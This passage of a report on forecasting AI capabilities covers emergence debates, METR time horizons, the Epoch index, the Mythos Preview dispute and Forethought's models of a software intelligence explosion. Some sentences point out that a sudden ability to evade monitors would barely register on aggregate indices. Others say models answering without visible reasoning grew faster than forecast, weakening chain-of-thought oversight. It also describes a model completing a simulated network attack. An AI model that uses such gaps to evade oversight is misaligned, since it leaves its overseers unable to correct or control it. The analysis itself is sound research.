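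The independence assumption is also a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Real mistakes cluster, since someone who misunderstands a job at the start gets most of it wrong. An AI agent may also notice an error and fix it. The 20-step table shows how a smooth improvement can look abrupt, but it shouldn't be used to forecast performance on actual work.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection a year earlier. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models even while their scores were still close to random. But they considered scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because the same pattern appeared on many classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. They also couldn't use the falling loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought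 the metric objection did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Averages can mislead much as scoring rules can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that combining easy and hard questions in one score can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows separately. It recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, question group or prompt changes, and whether something inside the model changed as well. A jump that passes all these checks is much better evidence of a sudden change in ability than a steep line on a graph.

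The objection refutes the strongest version of the claim, that abilities arrive with no earlier sign anyone could have measured. It doesn't show that people will measure the right sign in time, or that the gap between a useless system and a dangerous one will be wide enough for them to act.

### Why test scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice questions are also hard to predict, even though each question needs only one short answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the step in the calculation that makes scores hard to predict. They studied five families of models on twelve tests. No model had more than 13 billion parameters, so the results are out of date, but scores are still calculated the same way.

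A tester marks a multiple-choice question right only if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of the listed wrong answers. The probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could write next, tends to rise reliably with computing power. But suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

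On a science test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rose with computing power, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. After the researchers adjusted for the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, only 40% of questions met that standard, and marking answers simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Giving credit for partial confidence, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier paper, did little to restore predictability here. The metric objection mostly established that improvement is smooth, not that it is predictable.

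Other researchers have looked for a threshold in loss instead of model size. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work from 2024 claiming that scores on particular tasks become predictable only once the loss falls below a certain level. Above that level every model scores at chance, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues rely on a related finding, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ. A developer that keeps its data fixed could use this finding to forecast the abilities of larger models from its own smaller ones, but it is less useful to an outsider comparing companies that train on different text.

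OpenAI made prediction an engineering goal when it developed GPT-4, and its 2023 technical report described methods with "very predictable behavior across multiple scales". The company hoped to extend scaling laws from loss to particular tasks, because knowing before training roughly what a model will be able to do would help with decisions about safety and release. This was an early attempt by a leading developer. Lourie and colleagues describe the results of such attempts across the field as mixed, and cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

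Forecasts of this kind also cover only the tests that somebody selected, and nobody has a full list of what a model can do. GPT-4's developers, for example, could forecast a score on a programming test but not an ability that nobody had thought of.

### Luck in training

Researchers studying scaling usually train one model at each size. But training involves chance, because a random number called a *seed* determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to find out how much the seed matters.

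In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size might see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

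The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marks with a continuous score based on loss, so the choice of metric can't explain them. Some runs also began to succeed at a definite size, when models had three layers or when each layer had two attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. Most runs at that size still failed, so a developer who tried a single seed could wrongly conclude that such models were too small to learn the task.

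Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models from scratch 80 times, so they took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomised part of each. They then trained both further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The larger model scored about 25% or more in every run.

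Guessing among four options gives 25%, so much of the difference in that experiment was only between models that had learned to answer in the required format and models that hadn't. Still, the experiment shows that one training recipe can produce quite different results, and the split wasn't visible in the models' overall training loss. Equal loss therefore doesn't always mean equal ability, at least near the point where a model is only just able to learn something.

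A frontier developer normally trains its largest model once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. These results suggest that a good forecast would include both the chance that the model acquires an ability and how good it would be if it did. Luck may matter less for abilities well within a model's reach, since the larger models in the study usually succeeded more reliably. The experiments are too small to show how much repeated runs of a frontier model would differ.

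Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a likely cause of sudden jumps in ability inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. On tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the list, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

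Just before an ability appeared, several attention heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the few earlier tokens that mattered. To test whether this switch caused the improvement, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the improvement and imposed them on a copy of the model saved just before it. The earlier copy could then perform most of the task.

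One of their artificial tasks helps explain why the change is so abrupt. The model had to look at 16 random zeros and ones, find the three that mattered for each answer, and report whether an odd number of them were ones. Finding only two of the three doesn't visibly improve the model's accuracy, because the third can still reverse the answer. The models learned such patterns in sudden steps, but when the researchers steered the models' attention towards the correct positions, they learned smoothly and almost immediately.

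This is stronger evidence for real jumps than any benchmark score, since the researchers could switch the ability on by changing its apparent cause. But GPT-3 had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study, and current frontier models do jobs that combine many skills. If those skills arrive suddenly but at different times, performance on the whole job could still improve gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) also reports an abrupt change that doesn't show up in the loss curve, but a single model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to form words from Shakespeare is very weak evidence about frontier systems.

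### Seeing an ability coming

An abrupt change may still give some warning to people who know what to look for inside a model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 models that differed only in their random seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. Each model eventually learned to continue a passage by copying what had followed the same token earlier, but first it developed an attention head that focused on the previous token. When that head became strong enough, Howe's rule was to forecast that copying would begin 825 to 1,125 training steps later.

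Howe publicly committed to the rule before testing it on new models. The forecast range contained the true starting point in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The typical warning was about 975 steps, or 15% of the training needed to reach the ability. Watching the loss predicted the order in which the 30 original runs would succeed just as accurately, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning, and by then the change was already under way.

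Howe reports weaknesses in the rule. Halving the learning rate, which governs the size of each update to the weights, more than doubled the delay between the sign and the ability. A revised rule that made the delay proportional to training time then passed a blind test on all five runs. Howe also built a language in which the early attention head was useful for something else, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour eliminated the false alarms.

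Few papers on emergence test their forecasts this severely. But a single author did the work, using two-layer models and a simple ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. The same early sign came before copying in three public families of larger models, but there were too few comparable runs to test forecasts for individual seeds. A laboratory could use the method to predict skill at designing a new kind of cyberattack, for example, only if it knew which internal changes lead to that skill.

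*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that requires less knowledge of a model's workings. The researchers give the model an expert's written solution to a problem and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve the problem alone may still predict the crucial steps well when it reaches them. This is close to measuring accuracy on each of the 20 steps before the model has completed a whole task.

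They tried the method on 18 models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, using six hard tests in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They held back some of the tests to check the predictions. The predicted ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text. The method also roughly halved the error in forecasts of how accuracy would improve later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in computing power. For comparison, Google trained PaLM with about eight times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

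This approach works on models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it is more likely to carry over to frontier systems than the experiments on tiny models are. However, ranking existing models is easier than predicting when the next one will acquire a new ability. The approach also requires expert solutions, so for a dangerous ability, someone must first imagine the task and write out how to do it.

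In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the performance developers are likely to get from a given amount of computing power. They collected results for about 7,000 openly available models and model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that about 98% of models should fall below at each level of computing power used in pre-training. For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than half of what Google used for PaLM, that score was 54% on the hardest questions in a mathematics test.

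They fitted the lines to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the target. In mathematics, newer models kept doing better than the line predicted. Base models scored well below the line in mathematics and in following instructions. Much of what developers achieved in those two areas therefore came from training after pre-training, which a scaling law for pre-training loss alone would not capture.

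These checks covered only amounts of computing power that older models had already used, so they don't test predictions for models larger than any before. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training method or design could move the line upward without more computing power. Forecasters would notice only after developers had built more models above the line than expected.

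## How well capability trends have predicted new models

To predict a model's performance from scaling laws, forecasters need its size and the amount of its training data, which companies rarely publish for their best models. Most public forecasters therefore plot the results of leading models against their release dates and extend the line. They mainly use two measures. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score.

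### How the two measures work

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. A model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simple form, the curve is:

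Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. If *b* were 1, the model's 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success is about even across such tasks but varies from one to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project, and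 someone who already knew it would be faster.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works more like a set of linked exams. Epoch gives each model a capability score, *C*, and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results with this formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model can get an ECI score without taking every benchmark. When models reach full marks on an old benchmark, harder ones extend the scale, as long as some models have taken both. Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. The technology writer Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

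### A faster pace since 2024

METR first estimated that the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks. The doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series but only 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows less than fourfold in a year at the slower rate and about seventeenfold at the faster rate.

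Epoch found a change at about the same time, estimating in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, that means the time horizon doubles every four months. METR's estimate of 89 days may be a little too short. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

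Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times behind these figures come from a small, unrepresentative group of people working on unrealistic tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in those times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move any one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend itself could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

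The scale may also exaggerate the change of pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so models passed through this easier range at about the time the trend seemed to steepen.

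Progress on longer tasks has still been fast. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the horizon to nearly 5 hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would have brought it to about 10 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so this one result barely excludes the slower trend.

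Epoch's trend line gave a more precise forecast. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and a rise of 15 points a year would bring the score to about 166 in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch's page on the model lists its score as 167.

Both measures had a trend break in 2024, but neither has had a discontinuity. Opus 4.6 roughly doubled the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, in two months. Even at the old rate, a doubling equalled only about seven months of progress, whereas AI Impacts looked for discontinuities of at least ten years of progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect very fast progress that year because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which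 trains a model on scored attempts at tasks.

These results are weaker evidence about any single ability. If a model suddenly became good at evading a monitor, an index based on tests of coding, mathematics and science would hardly change. METR and Epoch also rely mostly on released models, so they may not detect a jump inside a company until months later.

A trend break can also reverse. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. By November 2026, neither measure showed clear signs of this slowdown.

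### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. Its system card, a technical report, included a graph of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI, which uses some internal tests. Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend line.

Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depended heavily on where it put the bend in that line. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope increased from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, three months later, it increased from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The higher figure is based on little more than the increase between two models announced two months apart, which is not enough to tell whether the pace has changed lastingly or one model was unusually good.

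*How good is Mythos?* compares the model with those of other companies, using public results and Epoch's published code. It estimates how far ahead of the earlier trend Mythos Preview was on several measures:

| Measure | Best estimate, in months ahead | Range, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with only its own models | 5 to 7 | Not given |
| ECI, with Epoch's choice of benchmarks | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
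| ECI, with some benchmarks replaced or added | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 10 | Not given |
| SWE-bench Pro (a newer test of the same skill) | 3 | Not given |
| Cybersecurity tests combined | 0.75 | Up to 2.6 |

The ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified is the least trustworthy figure. OpenAI had audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found 82 of them so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved only the other 418 problems would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved more than half of the flawed ones. It may have seen some of the answers in training, though Anthropic denied that memorised answers were the main reason for the improvement.

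The dates probably also make Mythos Preview look more advanced for its time than it was. The analysis dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, and companies often have a model for weeks or months before they release it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported faster progress in cybersecurity than the earlier trend implied. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, succeeded in two of ten. Before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. As with many emergent abilities, steady gains on the separate steps produced a sudden gain on the whole task. The simulation was easier than a real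 attack because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the company's earlier trend. That fits the explanation that Mythos Preview was above the trend simply because it was bigger, since it reportedly belonged to a new tier of models above Opus. Moving to a larger size gives a one-time gain that a company's next mid-sized model need not share. However, Opus 4.7 is poor evidence against a real acceleration, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help.

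Better evidence came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models, all better than any public model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. That explanation could fit the public models alone, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

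Anthropic's lower estimate of 1.86 therefore held up well, but its higher estimate of 4.28 did not. Yet the best ECI score across all companies rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the rate since 2024. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would reconcile these results. A company can't keep catching up once it leads, so if Anthropic's scores keep rising this fast, the best score across the industry should soon start rising faster too. How much of the acceleration came from AI doing research is a separate dispute.

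### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

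The foundation obtained that last score with its standard harness, the software around a model that shows it the current situation, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation also reports that the same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing a model's information over a long task.

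The standard score is better for comparing Astra with earlier models, but 99.9% is the better estimate of its capability. A safety team that used only the standard harness would have missed more than a third of what Astra could do on this test. Better software could produce a jump of this size without new training, even after a company has finished its safety tests and released the model.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus thinks that much of recent AI progress probably comes from tools such as harnesses and programs that check a model's work. He takes this as evidence that making language models larger will not by itself sustain the trend. The source of the improvement matters less to someone worried about sudden change, because an attacker can use the tools too.

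ARC-AGI-3 was less than six months old, so it had no long trend for Astra to break. The change barely affected the average of many tests, and Astra's ECI score was within about a point of the forecast. Average progress can be smooth even when one ability goes from almost absent to nearly complete between spring and autumn.

### When models outgrow the tests

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, curves with very different horizons fit the results about equally well, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. In May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Results above that level could fit either a faster or a slower trend.

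Marcus points out that the tasks are still hard enough if the required success rate is higher than 50%. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, well within METR's range. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80%, but much higher success rates are impractical to measure, and those matter most when an AI system runs something where one mistake is serious. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not score above 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

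The tasks in METR's earlier sets were all self-contained, but most work that takes people months involves other people. According to the same note, different reasonable choices of long tasks could therefore give quite different trends.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so a trend based on checkable tasks probably overstates progress on other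 tasks.

OpenAI has since proposed a measure with no maximum score. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 the company published the perplexity of its models after pre-training, which is another form of the loss used in scaling laws. Forecasters could follow it for years, but they would again find it hard to work out what a model with a given loss can do.

### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt thought a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached little more than 2 hours. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence.

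Expert panels have also tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its June survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The panel's mistakes about benchmarks do not show that those dates are too late, because high benchmark scores may not carry over to whole jobs.

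Data from inside AI companies suggest that much of the gain on benchmarks does not carry over to real work. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI systems completing software tasks that take people months by about the end of 2026. Naam compares such forecasts with records of research work. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he finds that AI agents could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Task lengths extrapolated from the ECI were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

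Results look worse at an 80% success threshold than at lower ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a given low success rate had roughly doubled or more in seven months. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents with this record can speed up a researcher who checks their work, but they could not be relied on to complete a long project unsupervised.

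One forecast of a safety-relevant measure was wrong by years. *Think Fast* estimated the time horizon of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). Using data up to April 2026, it gave a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, although Astra did so well on the tasks that anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. Safety checks that rely on reading a model's chain of thought may therefore lose their value sooner than the trend suggested.

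## AI research done by AI as a source of rapid change

The trends that METR and Epoch measure come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems take over that work, those trends may be a poor guide to what follows. Researchers have used a model from economics to study how fast Good's "intelligence explosion" would happen, and AI companies have begun to publish data on how far AI has taken over their research.

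### How the loop works

Developers improve AI by using more computing power or by writing better software, which here means everything except the hardware: training methods, model designs, training data and the programs that surround a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper by Eth and Davidson, considers what would happen if AI systems did all the software research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. The loop would run like this:

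1. A company trains an AI that can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. It uses the chips that trained this AI to run many copies of it, and sets them to work on software.
3. The copies find improvements. Some let the same chips run more copies, and others make each copy a better researcher.
4. The larger and more skilled workforce looks for the next improvements.

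Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that can train a frontier model can also run many copies of it as researchers. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that such a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at first, and many millions within a few years. The first AI researchers might be slow, though. If a copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would then shorten that time.

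In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems that do AI research help build better ones, and progress accelerates with no increase in computing hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this software loop from loops in which AI improves the design of chips or the factories that make them. Those would also add to AI progress, but they depend on physical work that takes time. The software loop gets most of the attention because it could run inside a company's existing data centres.

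### When progress speeds up

Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. When AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the number of copies that the available chips can run, so after two months there are two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two AIs finish them in a month and a half. Each later doubling is quicker still if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each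 time. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. At exactly twice as many, every doubling takes two months.

The general version uses two quantities. *A* is the level of software, measured by how much research the AIs can do on the fixed hardware, and *E* is all the research effort so far. In suitable units:

A = Eʳ

The exponent *r* is the number of times software (A) doubles each time cumulative effort (E) doubles. To double A, the AIs must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. The workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

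Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. This table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and follows the loop for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |

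If the first doubling took six months instead, every time in the table would be six times as long.

At *r* = 1.2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in a little over nine months, which is impossible. Software can only get so efficient, so *r* would have to fall as the AIs approached that limit. A value above 1 therefore means that progress speeds up at first, but it doesn't determine how much software improves before the speed-up ends. Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson work out the case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. They think the best AI systems now improve at roughly this rate when hardware growth is included. In this case, though, the systems improving at that rate could already match expert researchers.

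The formula also treats a thousand researchers working for a day as equal to one working for a thousand days. In practice, researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Forethought's later model allows for this by multiplying the exponent, 1/r − 1, by a number below 1. If that number were 0.5, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take 7.8 months instead of 6.3. The correction makes acceleration more gradual but cannot turn it into a slowdown, because the exponent keeps its sign.

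### Estimates of r

The value of *r* can be estimated before AI systems do the research themselves, because human researchers have been improving AI software for decades. If their cumulative effort in a field doubled five times while the efficiency of its software doubled seven times, *r* would be 1.4.

That is the central estimate for image recognition in work by Epoch that Forethought relies on. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.6 for how little data a system needs when it learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A preliminary estimate for language models was at least as high as the one for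 image recognition.

The estimates are too uncertain to support a confident conclusion. For image recognition, Epoch's range for *r* was 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Counting researchers in one field also misses ideas that came from other fields. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on image recognition. If research effort in those other fields grew more slowly, including it would raise the estimate of *r*.

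A more serious problem is that human researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, so the progress credited to them in the estimates came partly from bigger experiments. In the software loop, the workforce grows while the hardware stays the same.

This error could be large if research output depends on both labour and computing power, and computing power has two thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of research spending at frontier companies. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would then multiply output by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The value of *r* that matters for the loop would be a third of the historical one. For image recognition it would drop from 1.4 to about 0.5, and of Epoch's five fields only the logic puzzles would stay above 1.

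Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, adjusts its estimate of *r* for computing power. It also adjusts in the opposite direction, because the historical data describe a growing number of human researchers, whereas AI researchers would become more intelligent as well as more numerous. After both adjustments, Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of these two adjustments, and there is little evidence for either, particularly for how much better research gets when the researchers are smarter than any person.

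### How many years could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Research labour increases 900-fold, but software progress speeds up much less, because the AIs all need chips for their experiments. The simulation assumes that software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

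They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who expected AI progress as a whole to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5 (a type of average that gives less weight to very high answers). Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so a fivefold speed-up overall means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, the overall figure rose to 14. The survey is weak evidence because it had only five respondents, and their answers differed so much between two versions of the same question.

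The simulation also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The follow-up paper estimates that software efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten. About four of these would make AI learn as efficiently as people do, and the paper acknowledges that estimating the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork.

From thousands of combinations of these numbers, Forethought gets the following odds for how much progress better software alone would produce:

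| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from o3, which could work through hard problems in mathematics and programming. According to the first row of the table, a similar advance would probably take a year or less if it started from systems that already matched top human researchers.

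Those odds reflect Forethought's judgment, since it chose the ranges that went into the simulation, and it warns that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". It is more confident in a rougher conclusion, that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but could not be thirty times as fast without some fundamentally new way of building AI. The model doesn't support a transition of days or weeks, which Bostrom found plausible, or of seconds, which Yudkowsky allowed for. Forethought also cites Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that the loop would improve software by more than a factor of ten.

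The lower row depends heavily on *r* being high and the limits being far away. The upper row depends less on these assumptions, because a large enough initial speed-up could deliver three years of progress before diminishing returns set in. Both rows assume that the company never pauses to let people understand what the AIs have built or check that it is safe.

### What could slow the loop down

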